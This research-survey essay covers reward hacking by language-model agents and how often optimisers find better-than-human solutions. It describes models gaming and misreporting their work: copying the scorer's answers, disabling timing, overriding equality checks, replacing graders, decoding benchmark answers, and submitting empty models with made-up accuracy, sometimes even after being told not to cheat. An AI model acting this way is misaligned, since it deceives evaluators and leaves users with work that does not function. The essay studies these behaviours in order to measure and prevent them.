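METR describes several exploits by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. The scorer had already calculated the correct answer for comparison, so o3 wrote code that found this answer in the scorer's running program and returned it. The code also switched off the step that let the scorer measure the real running time. In another case, o3 redefined the "equals" operation so that its output would match anything. In a third, it replaced the function that marked programming-contest solutions with one that always reported success.

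The details are ingenious, but copying the answer, stopping the clock and replacing the examiner are not strange ideas in the way that a robot walking on its elbows is strange. Special-casing, in which a program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem, is even more ordinary. Most programmers have probably thought of doing it.

These exploits seem to fit the second meaning of "would not consider", in which people think of an option but reject it because of a norm. METR had paid people to attempt the same tasks, offering more for better scores, and knows of only one case in which a person cheated as the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did so. METR also can't tell from this comparison how many people noticed the exploits and decided against them.

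The first premise of the pessimistic argument therefore needs adjusting for language models. METR's designers knew that agents might cheat, and they had tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make the tasks robust. They had anticipated the general kind of exploit but missed particular ways of carrying it out.

Some exploits are less familiar. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched the internet for the encoded answers and tried to decode them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. People also look up test answers, but they rarely have to identify the test first.

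### How often o3 exploited the scoring

METR tested o3 on two sets of tasks. HCAST covers a broad range of software work, while RE-Bench consists of research-engineering problems in AI, such as making a training program run faster. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 had exploited the scoring in 0.7 percent of HCAST runs. The rate on RE-Bench was more than 43 times as high, or about 30 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 exploited the scoring in every run.

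On RE-Bench the model could read the whole scoring function. METR suggests that this made the function easier to bypass and may also have introduced the idea of bypassing it into the model's reasoning. But RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

Both rates may be too low. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run of the tasks where it had found cheating. HCAST caps every score, so METR instead had another language model flag suspicious runs for people to check. When METR tried both ways of flagging runs on an older model, it found five cases in total. The high scores revealed three of them and the language model revealed four, so each method missed at least one.

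METR also asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploits did follow the user's intention, so either it didn't always recognise them as cheating or it didn't always say so.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR took a task in which o3 often planned an exploit in its first response and ran it 20 times with each of several instructions. According to Rogero's copy of the results, o3 cheated in 80 percent of runs both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat." It cheated in 70 percent when METR asked it not to reward hack, and in 95 percent when METR asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase to 95 percent may be chance, because it represents 19 runs instead of 16.

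In another version, METR told the model that the work would help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts. The model still planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the story was somewhat contrived and that the model might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

### The effect of reasoning training

METR suspects that training is the cause. METR's tasks probably resemble the environments where models learn to get high scores more than those where they learn to follow people's wishes. Researchers can examine this by testing a model on tasks that offer an exploit, before and after its reasoning training, and comparing the results.

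*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests agents in eight exploitable settings, five of which involve no coding. In a data-entry setting, the agent has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The checking program checks only the format of the answers, so the agent can score by making up an answer for that task. In a sales setting, it's the last day of the quarter, and the agent can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague. In a customer-service setting, the agent has to send each customer a link for rating its work, and the exploit is to leave out the link more often when the customer is angry.

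In all four pairs of models tested, the version with more reasoning training exploited the scoring more often. The relative increase ranged from 32 to 170 percent, so a model that exploited the scoring on 10 percent of tasks before the extra training would do so on about 13 to 27 percent afterwards. In the pair with the smallest increase, the version with less reasoning training had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. In the other three pairs, the rate rose by at least 56 percent.

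The average relative increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. This fits METR's suspicion, since much of the training consisted of coding problems. But part of the rise may come from greater ability. An agent must be able to use the file system before it can fake an entry in it, and before reasoning training the models often struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings.

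Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, exploited 0.6 percent of tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from that initial training to reinforcement learning, exploited 13.9 percent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with another reasoning model, R1, and found a relative increase of only 56 percent. The two results don't conflict, because both the tasks and the models differed, but they give little idea of how large an increase to expect elsewhere. Thaman also notes that V3 and R1-Zero differ in all of their later training, so the comparison is strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning.

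Reasoning for longer on a given task affected the rate of exploitation much less than the training did. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models with a low and a high reasoning allowance. All six exploited the scoring more often with the high allowance, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate. Two Claude models exploited the scoring at least as often with no reasoning as with a large allowance.

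### Why the Claude models look different in two studies

Thaman's benchmark contains realistic jobs that take several steps, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Exploit rates for the 13 models tested ranged from 0 to 13.9 percent, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found the lowest rates in Claude models, but those rates were above zero. In one data-entry run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an article missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary of the article in the required format.

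Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only Claude model tested in both studies, and Thaman reports a rate of 3.9 percent for it. The tasks also differ. Every task in Thaman's benchmark has an honest solution, but in several of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' eight settings an honest agent can't get full marks, for example because one of the tests passes only with a wrong answer or because there are too few valid sales to meet the quota. A model that never cheats when it can do the work might still cheat when it can't.

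Thaman's harder versions of the tasks support this explanation. They have more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but the same exploits are available. The median number of steps in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23. These are the exploit rates for seven of the models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
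| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be chance, although the increases for the two best Claude models are too small to be convincing on their own. This resembles evolutionary search, which often finds exploits because they are easier to reach than real solutions. That advantage grows when the real solution takes longer.

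*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also found that agents used exploits more often as tasks became harder. The researchers planted exploits in text-based games, such as a file containing the answer to a word puzzle, and recorded how often agents used them. Across 12 models, the average rate was 17.2 percent, and individual models ranged from 8.5 to 28.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the hidden answer in only 1.8 percent of the runs that offered one, but it used a planted bug in 36 percent of the runs that contained one. People, including speedrunners, also disagree about whether using a bug in a game is cheating.

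Claude models have higher figures in tests that offered other opportunities for exploits. Rogero cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to exploit an early version of one set of tasks in about 80 percent of its attempts. The survey also cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor, in which an AI reviewer judged that 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on a software benchmark came from retrieving a known fix rather than working one out. Rogero selected these cases to show a problem, so the rates aren't typical.

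The second figure also depends on what the designer wanted. A maintainer with a buggy program would usually be glad if someone found and applied the official fix. Retrieving the fix is a problem only in a test, which is meant to find out whether the model could have produced it. Similarly, one task in Thaman's benchmark requires the agent to extract certain identifiers from a large log. In one run, o3 found a file that already listed them and copied the list, taking two steps instead of the usual eight or so. The identifiers were correct, but Thaman counts the run as an exploit.

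In a much clearer case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model, and it found that the checking program never opened the file containing the model. It submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. A user who relied on that submission would have had no working model.

### What happens when the scoring is harder to exploit

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit by moving the grader out of the agent's reach, removing files the agent didn't need, randomly varying the intermediate outputs, and checking each step. Together, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Protecting the grader was the most effective single change and reduced the rate to 3.8 percent on its own.

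The starting rate of 6.5 percent is higher than the simple average of the 13 models' rates on the standard tasks, which is about 4.6 percent, so the two figures may not cover the same runs. The fall is large by either measure. The agents completed 83.2 percent of tasks correctly before the extra protection was added and 82.8 percent after, which suggests that it didn't hinder honest work.

*OWE-Bench* shows what agents do when the designers have worked hard to prevent cheating. Agents get between 4 and 18 hours for each of its 26 engineering tasks, and a separate program that they can't reach grades the results on hidden cases. While building the tasks, the researchers looked for weaknesses by telling agents to get high scores without doing the engineering, sometimes giving them the grader's source code.

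In the benchmark's later audit, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 percent) contained an attempted exploit. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate, at 5.3 percent. Some agents tampered with grading tools or tried to guess the random seeds behind hidden answers, but tampering with the grader never raised a score. In seven trials, Argon wrote shortcuts that worked only for the public example programs, and all seven failed the hidden checks. In the ten least clear-cut attempts, agents copied shapes from published examples in a design task. Without those, the overall rate is 1.0 percent.

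The audit included attempts that failed or that agents later reversed, which most of the other studies don't count in the same way. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any reward, and the researchers then set those scores to zero.

This matters because users often run an agent several times and keep the highest-scoring result. If 1.3 percent of attempts at every task were exploits, and an exploit always outscored honest work, the highest-scoring of eight attempts would be an exploit about 10 percent of the time. But with a grader like the one in *OWE-Bench*, most exploits score badly, so keeping the highest-scoring attempt tends to remove them.

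The low rate covers only deliberate exploits. On the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every check the agent could see but scored zero on the hidden cases. The agent may have been trying to do the work properly, but these solutions, like the wrong patches in program repair, don't do the job. For a user who has only the visible checks, they are a more common problem than deliberate exploits.

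### Whether knowing the goal is enough

On a hopeful reading of this evidence, the main difficulty in the older cases was that nobody could write down everything the designer wanted, and a language model already has much of that knowledge. A designer who can't list every exploit can ask the model to follow her intention, and the model can work out which exploits that rules out. On this view, the remaining exploits come from unclear instructions and flawed training, which developers can correct.

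Some results support this reading. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the data-entry agents to skip any task they couldn't do, and exploit rates fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7 percent. A direct instruction not to use the relevant exploit brought rates close to zero in the sales setting but reduced them much less in the coding settings. A designer can give such an instruction only if she has thought of the exploit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a more general ban on unintended behaviour reduced exploits in all five models but didn't eliminate them.

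Models may also fail to recognise that something is an exploit. Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, 72 percent of the exploits were explicitly justified, often on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient. One agent argued, as a sensible employee might, that checking a metadata folder would be quicker than searching hundreds of megabytes of logs. Clearer rules should help in cases like this, because the model has misjudged what the designer would allow.

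The other reading is that a model can know what people want without acting on it. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* separates knowledge from behaviour unusually well. In one experiment, models had instructions to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". When asked separately, every large model always recognised that the user wanted more than one. Yet Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and it usually did so even when it had 10,000 to give.

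The Qwen models understood the request just as well but generally gave more than one ring, so understanding can't explain the difference in behaviour. However, the prompt had supplied the conflicting goal, so a model that gave only one ring was following one of its instructions. The experiment shows that models can exploit a loophole they understand, but it doesn't show that they would look for one unprompted.

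The evidence from o3 is closer to the real problem because, apart from asking for a good score, METR's prompts requested nothing that conflicted with the designer's intention. Rogero also describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that taught o3 what people wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then tested cases where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as training went on. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face seems to fit this pattern, since METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked.

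More capable models presumably understand more, but Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether they exploit less, as they should if understanding were enough. Two of the studies in the survey found that more capable models generally exploit more, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third found that they exploit less. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same software, often enough to make its measured time horizon unreliable.

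A model may also misjudge whether its work serves a goal, even when it can state that goal correctly. *OWE-Bench* asked all 14 models to forecast how their solutions would do on the hidden cases. Every model was too optimistic, by an average of 21 points out of 100. In half of the runs, the agent had mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as far off.

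The second reading fits the evidence better, because o3 exploited tasks even though it could say that the user would object. But the first is partly right, because a plain instruction can't work without knowledge of the goal. Many language models change their behaviour when told what the user wants, which was impossible with the CoastRunners agent. How much they change it seems to depend on what their training rewarded.

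Developers could therefore try to train the behaviour away by penalising every exploit they detect. METR warns that this may teach a model to use exploits that the detector misses and to leave them out of its written reasoning. It suggests using a detected exploit to fix the scoring instead, so that it stops earning a reward. According to Rogero, Anthropic told models during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, so that doing so no longer meant disobeying anyone. This made the models less likely to go on to other unwanted behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, but Anthropic recommends it only alongside other safeguards.

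## How often the machine's solution beats the human one

Studies of exploits don't tell us how often a machine's solution is better than the one a person would have found. That depends on three questions, which are easy to confuse:

1. On what share of tasks does the machine's solution beat the human one?
2. What share of the machine's strange solutions are improvements?
3. What share of the machine's wins are strange?

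Suppose a machine and a person attempt the same 100 tasks, and the machine does better on 30. On 40 of the tasks, the machine's solution is strange, meaning that people would rarely propose it, and 6 of these strange solutions beat the person's. The machine then wins on 30 percent of tasks, 15 percent of its strange solutions are improvements, and 20 percent of its wins are strange. Someone who hears only about the 6 strange wins could easily overestimate all three figures.

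Researchers have reasonable data on the first question for mathematics and games, but the data for engineering are disputed. Answering the second and third also requires a measure of how strange each solution is, which hardly anyone records. The nearest evidence on the second is the share of high-scoring solutions that turn out to be worthless. For example, 105 of GenProg's 110 patches were wrong. Researchers have only scattered observations on the third.

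### Why lists of examples can't supply a rate

The best-known evidence about surprising solutions comes from collections of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues published 32, chosen from about 90 submissions. Nobody knows how many experiments the submitters had run, or how many ended in an ordinary solution, a dull failure or an unrecorded surprise. The ratio of 32 to 90 is only the share of submissions that the editors accepted.

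A collection of anecdotes can't reliably show the balance between exploits and improvements either, because people may find one kind more worth telling. Suppose 1,000 searches each produce one surprise, and 100 of the surprises are exploits and 900 are improvements. If researchers write up 30 percent of the exploits but only 2 percent of the improvements, the collection will contain 30 exploits and 18 improvements. Exploits will make up 63 percent of the collection, even though they were only 10 percent of the surprises.

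Krakovna's list of specification gaming, which had about 60 entries in 2020, includes only exploits. It shows that exploits occur in many kinds of system and is useful for working out how they arise, but it can't be used to estimate what share of surprising solutions are exploits.

Scientific journals probably have the opposite bias. A design that beats the human record makes a good paper, but when a search produces an absurd design, the researcher usually fixes the scoring and runs it again. To estimate a rate, researchers need to choose the tasks before they know the results and report every outcome.

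### AlphaEvolve's record in mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to this, largely because of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search over programs. A language model changes the candidate programs, and a program supplied by the user scores them.

For most mathematical problems, the evolved programs are search methods. Each gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

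In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues tested their system on more than 50 open problems. They reported that it matched the best-known solution in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, extended the work to 67 problems. The team included the mathematician Terence Tao, and it set out to report every problem it tried, including those it attempted only briefly. Two of the 67 are games and puzzles that the researchers added to test a variant of the system. They give no totals for the other 65, but their descriptions suggest roughly the following:

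- On 23 problems, AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier result in at least one of the cases tried.
- On 30, it matched or nearly matched the best-known result, or looked for a counterexample to a conjecture and found none.
- On 8, it fell clearly short.
- Another 4 are hard to place, for example because the team ran no separate experiment or had no earlier record to compare with.

One win was on the problem of choosing as many points as possible from a 64 by 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Earlier researchers had found a set of 110 points and suspected that a set of 112 was possible, but had failed to find one in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days. It also raised the record for how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, from 592 to 593 in 11 dimensions.

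AlphaEvolve failed on some problems, including one where it had to find the longest sequence of plus and minus ones in which certain sums stay small. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms, but AlphaEvolve reached only 200 without a hint and 380 with one.

By this count the system won on 35 percent of problems, but the figure depends on which problems the researchers included. For at least 10 of the 65, mathematicians already knew the best possible answer, so the system could at best tie. Excluding those 10 raises the share to 42 percent. The system may also have found no counterexample to some conjectures because they are true.

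The figure also depends on what counts as one problem. AlphaEvolve gets credit for a win on the problem of placing points so that no three form a small triangle, because it beat the record for 11 points in an equilateral triangle. It beat none of the records for points in a square. If each combination of shape and number of points counted as a separate problem, its win rate would probably be much lower.

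The improvements also vary greatly in size. For one constant, AlphaEvolve lowered the upper bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. For another, which compares the sums and differences of whole numbers, it raised the lower bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219.

### Who was the human opponent?

Most of these comparisons are between AlphaEvolve and the best result that people had published by a certain date. Dozens of mathematicians had competed for years on some of the problems, but the baseline was easier to beat on others. In two problems about overlapping thin shapes, for example, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by the mathematician Uri Keich for particular numbers of shapes, but Keich's construction established how the area shrinks as the number of shapes grows without limit. When the researchers asked for a general method, AlphaEvolve's first attempts did worse than Keich's construction for large numbers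 of shapes.

Which solution is better can also change within months. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in another problem about sums and differences from 1.1447 to 1.1584, but mathematicians soon raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original ones. In a probability problem, the best human bound had been 0.367 for about six months. AlphaEvolve reached 0.389 within hours and without expert hints. That would have been a record, but two mathematicians had meanwhile reached 0.4007, so it is counted above as a failure.

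People also contributed to the machine's solutions. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. It beat the record for difference bases (sets of whole numbers whose differences cover a whole range) only after the researchers gave it code for a known construction. For the isosceles problem, they told it that the best sets were probably almost symmetrical and had most of their points near the edge.

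In another case, they told the system only that a construction of a certain size existed. It had previously failed to find one that good, but after this hint it soon got close and eventually succeeded. A person working on an open problem doesn't usually know what size is achievable.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes similar work over a longer period. The experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring so that the system moved towards valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, perhaps because the mathematicians could more often state exactly what they wanted. In both cases, a win is fairly described as people with AlphaEvolve beating people without it.

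### Leaky verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited a flaw in the scoring program, or verifier. It happened on the first problem they tried, where the goal was to find a function that makes a certain integral large. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integral numerically. The search always ended with a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high. For related problems, they allowed only functions made of flat steps of equal width, which are much easier to integrate correctly, and AlphaEvolve beat several records.

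The second case involved networks of points joined by edges. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given density of edges. Mathematicians already knew the answer, which forms a curve. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 networks, each plotted as one point on a graph of triangles against edges. The researchers joined the plotted points with straight lines and scored the result by the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

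But the true curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on the same arc passes below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible. The researchers noticed because the resulting area was smaller than the area under the proven optimum. They replaced the straight lines with limits that hold for every network, and the search converged on the correct curve.

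The third case was a guessing game, in which AlphaEvolve's programs could pay to question a cheap language model that had been given a hidden mathematical function and instructed never to reveal it. The search found a way of asking whether the function was periodic that sometimes made the model repeat the formula in its reply. The best programs then specialised in getting the formula this way quickly. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" stopped this, although its answers were often wrong.

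The rate of exploits can't be calculated from these three cases in 67 problems, because the researchers describe them to explain their methods and don't say how many runs contained exploits. They also blocked some exploits in advance. For instance, when they searched for seven cylinders that all touch one another, they required the cylinders to meet inside a fixed cube, so that nearly parallel cylinders couldn't score through rounding errors.

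An exploit was easy to catch in the network problem because no valid solution could beat the known optimum. On an open problem, an unexpectedly good score could be the real improvement researchers hope for, so they need a check that doesn't share the verifier's weakness, such as repeating the calculation with exact fractions or proving that the construction works.

A surprising result can also be right and reveal a mistake by the designers. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the researchers thought they knew which inequalities of a certain form were true, and used AlphaEvolve to look for polynomials that ruled out the rest. It ruled out fewer than they expected. When they examined its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a condition in the problem, and that more of the inequalities might be true. Another mathematician later proved them.

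### Later systems and unsolved problems

Other researchers have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that one of them matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmark problems. This compares the two systems with each other, so it doesn't show how often either beats people.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 problems. People had already solved 10 of them, which serve as a check. The other 103 had no known solution of the required kind. Depending on the problem, that solution would be an exact formula for a number that people can only approximate, a construction that beats a published record, or an object that may not exist.

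The best of nine models, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 7 of the 10 old problems and 6 of the 103 open ones. Experts checked all six new solutions. Six models solved none of the open problems.

The 6 percent success rate is hard to compare with AlphaEvolve's 35 percent because the tests were very different. Wang and colleagues excluded problems that ordinary numerical search could solve, the kind of problem that suits AlphaEvolve best. Nearly all their figures also come from a single attempt per problem, whereas AlphaEvolve ran for hours or days and often had expert advice.

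HorizonMath also gives some evidence of how many high-scoring solutions are exploits. When a problem asks for an exact formula, a program compares the model's answer with a very accurate numerical value. A model can pass by calculating the number instead of finding a formula, so the instructions forbid this, and a language model checks each answer for violations. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6 Sol had 13 accepted solutions and another 16 answers that passed the numerical check but broke the rules. Across the eight models for which the researchers give both figures, the checker accepted 43 solutions and rejected 147 that had passed the numerical check.

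More than three-quarters of the answers that passed the first check were therefore not what the designers wanted. This share doesn't measure how often solutions that people would not consider are better, because the designers had foreseen these methods and banned them by name. The share is probably high partly because honest solutions were so hard to find, and for some problems may not exist. The checker can also make mistakes.

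Wang and colleagues mention more spectacular results from 2026, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ten advances by OpenAI's Astra model. These results show what the systems can do at their best, but we can't calculate a success rate without also knowing how many problems the systems failed to solve.

The third question, how many of the wins are strange, can be answered only from impressions. Some of AlphaEvolve's constructions look very odd, such as a function made of 50,000 irregular steps. But Georgiev and colleagues think the system excels at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics, which people had missed because the right combination of standard ideas takes so long to find. One of its constructions in four dimensions was nearly the same as a published one that the researchers hadn't shown it. If they are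 right, many of its wins come more from long searches through standard ideas than from strange ones.

### Move 37

Go provides a clear example of a strange move that was also good. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and the stone worked well with others that the program played much later.

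*In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reported that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a person playing the move. The estimate came from a part of the program trained on a large collection of games to predict human moves. AlphaGo chose the move anyway because of its further training and its search through future moves. In the terms used for other optimisers, the move was very rare in the base distribution but had a high score.

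Move 37 was unusual because it was good despite having only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a person. The odds alone are less remarkable than they sound, because there are over 300 legal moves at that point in a game. If 200 of them each had a chance of 1 in 10,000, people would play one of those 200 about 2 percent of the time, or perhaps twice in a long game.

Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which also had odds of about 1 in 10,000 of being played, according to AlphaGo. AlphaGo replied badly and then played several moves that looked bizarre and were poor. Its strange moves therefore helped it win one game and lose another in a match that it won 4–1.

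As in chess, the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange winning move can't be an exploit the way circling in the CoastRunners lagoon was. This makes Go a poor guide to tasks with a flawed proxy, but the game does show that people can overlook good solutions even in something they have studied for thousands of years.

A study of professional Go games suggests that people had been overlooking some good moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning. Human play improved markedly after programs became better than people. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these new moves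 became associated with better decisions.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2021) found in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* that professional Go players improved most early in the game, when there are too many possibilities to calculate. Younger players improved more than older ones.

Both studies used a program to rate the quality of moves. Players who copy programs will tend to get high ratings, so part of the measured improvement may be imitation. But programs of this kind beat every human player, so their ratings are much better evidence of a move's quality than a commentator's first reaction.

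Go would be a good game for answering the second and third questions, because a program can estimate how likely a person is to play a move and how good the move is. Researchers could take every move from a large set of machine games, pick out those that a person would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing, and count how many are better than the move people usually play. Both of these studies examined human moves, so neither made this count.

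In video games, the result depends heavily on which humans the machine is compared with. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) scored higher than a standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a common test set, but the benchmark came from a tester with limited practice. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared the leading agents of the time with human world records and found the agents far behind on most games.

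### Unpredictable without being better

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind. Superior intelligence is only one way for this to happen, though Move 37 can make it seem that people fail to predict a machine because it is better than they are.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* begins with the chess program Deep Blue. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves. So if it plays better than you, you can't predict all its moves.

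A system that people can't predict isn't necessarily better than they are at the task. In a rich domain, it may be unpredictable because it searches a part of the space that people find hard to think about, even though they are more competent overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description, and most of the cases in earlier sections do too. Karl Sims's falling creatures surprised him, but they weren't better walkers than a person could have designed.

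*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes programs trained only to defeat KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. They won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo by steering it into positions where it blundered. But amateurs could beat these programs, because the programs' strange play worked only against KataGo's particular weakness.

In a domain as narrow as noughts and crosses, people can anticipate even a perfect player. Arbital adds that this holds only if the machine is confined to the game, because every computer is also part of the physical world, where there are far more options. Layzell's accidental radio receivers are a modest real example of an optimiser using such options.

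In the strong form of the idea, an agent's solution relies on facts that people don't know, so people wouldn't recognise it as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century would understand cooling a house by running cold river water over its surfaces. A sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them, though they would feel the cool air once the machine was running.

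This limits how far a designer can rely on her own judgement of a strange solution. If she rejects whatever she can't understand, she will reject the air conditioner along with the exploits. She can't use the original score to tell them apart, because both score well. She has to test the solution against a measure that is closer to the goal.

### Prizes for human-competitive designs

The Humies, an annual competition held since 2004 at the main conference on evolutionary computation, awards prizes for machine-produced results that are "human-competitive". An entry has to meet at least one of eight criteria, such as matching or improving on a patented invention, equalling a result that a scientific journal once accepted as new, or competing well against people in a regulated contest.

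In *Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* (2010), John Koza, who developed genetic programming, counted at least 76 such results. Genetic programming is the form of evolutionary search that breeds programs or other structures of variable size. The results cover circuits, antennas, lenses, controllers, game playing and software repair.

The 76 results can't be turned into a success rate, because researchers nominate their own successes for the prizes and nobody counts the searches that produced nothing worth entering. An entry can also qualify as "competitive" without being better than human work, since equalling a decades-old patent is enough.

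The prizes have gone to some results that lasted, such as NASA's evolved antennas in 2004, and to some that didn't. An early version of GenProg won gold in 2009, but in 2015 Qi and colleagues showed that most of the patches in GenProg's later evaluations were wrong.

Koza observes that when genetic programming matched the function of a patented invention, it mostly did so in a new way that wouldn't have infringed the patent. If he is right, many of the machine's successes differed from the human solution. But a design can differ enough from a patented one to avoid infringement without looking strange to an engineer.

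### The dispute over chip floorplanning

The most bitter argument about whether a machine beats human designers is about the layout of computer chips. Engineers must decide where to put a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory, and then fit millions of small ones around them. A poor layout makes the wires longer, so the chip runs slower and uses more power.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent to place a chip's large components. The agent's reward was a proxy that combined estimates of wire length, congestion and density. The Google team reported that the method produced layouts in under six hours that were better than or comparable to those of human experts on all key measures. Their main comparison tested the method against human layouts and RePlAce, an academic program,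 on five blocks from Google's AI chips.

The critics' main objection was that the baselines were too weak. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the missing parts of Google's published code and tested it on public designs. Commercial software generally did better than Google's method, and so did simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that gradually stops accepting changes for the worse. The team also found that a layout's proxy score was a poor guide to the quality of the finished design. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, which sells layout software, was even more critical in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024).

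Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the method as described. They said the critics' version wasn't first trained on other chips, a step Google's paper treats as central. They also said it had much less computing power, stopped training too soon, and used older chip technology. Google says it has used the method in several generations of its AI chips, where it produced shorter wires than the company's engineers did.

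*Nature* attached a warning to the original paper while investigating the criticism. The journal did not retract the paper, and in September 2024 it published an addendum from the Google team, who also released a pretrained model.

The dispute is unsettled, largely because each side has tested something different. Google tested its method on private chip designs that outsiders can't examine. The critics used public designs, and Google says they misused the method. The layouts' use in real chips is good evidence that they work, but it can't show that they are better than what the strongest rival software would have produced for the same blocks, which is the comparison the critics want.

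### When cheating counts as success

An even larger disagreement can arise within a single set of results. METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people take on each task and fits a curve that relates this time to the agent's chance of success.

In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited the scoring. For the same behaviour, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and over 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) if they count as successes.

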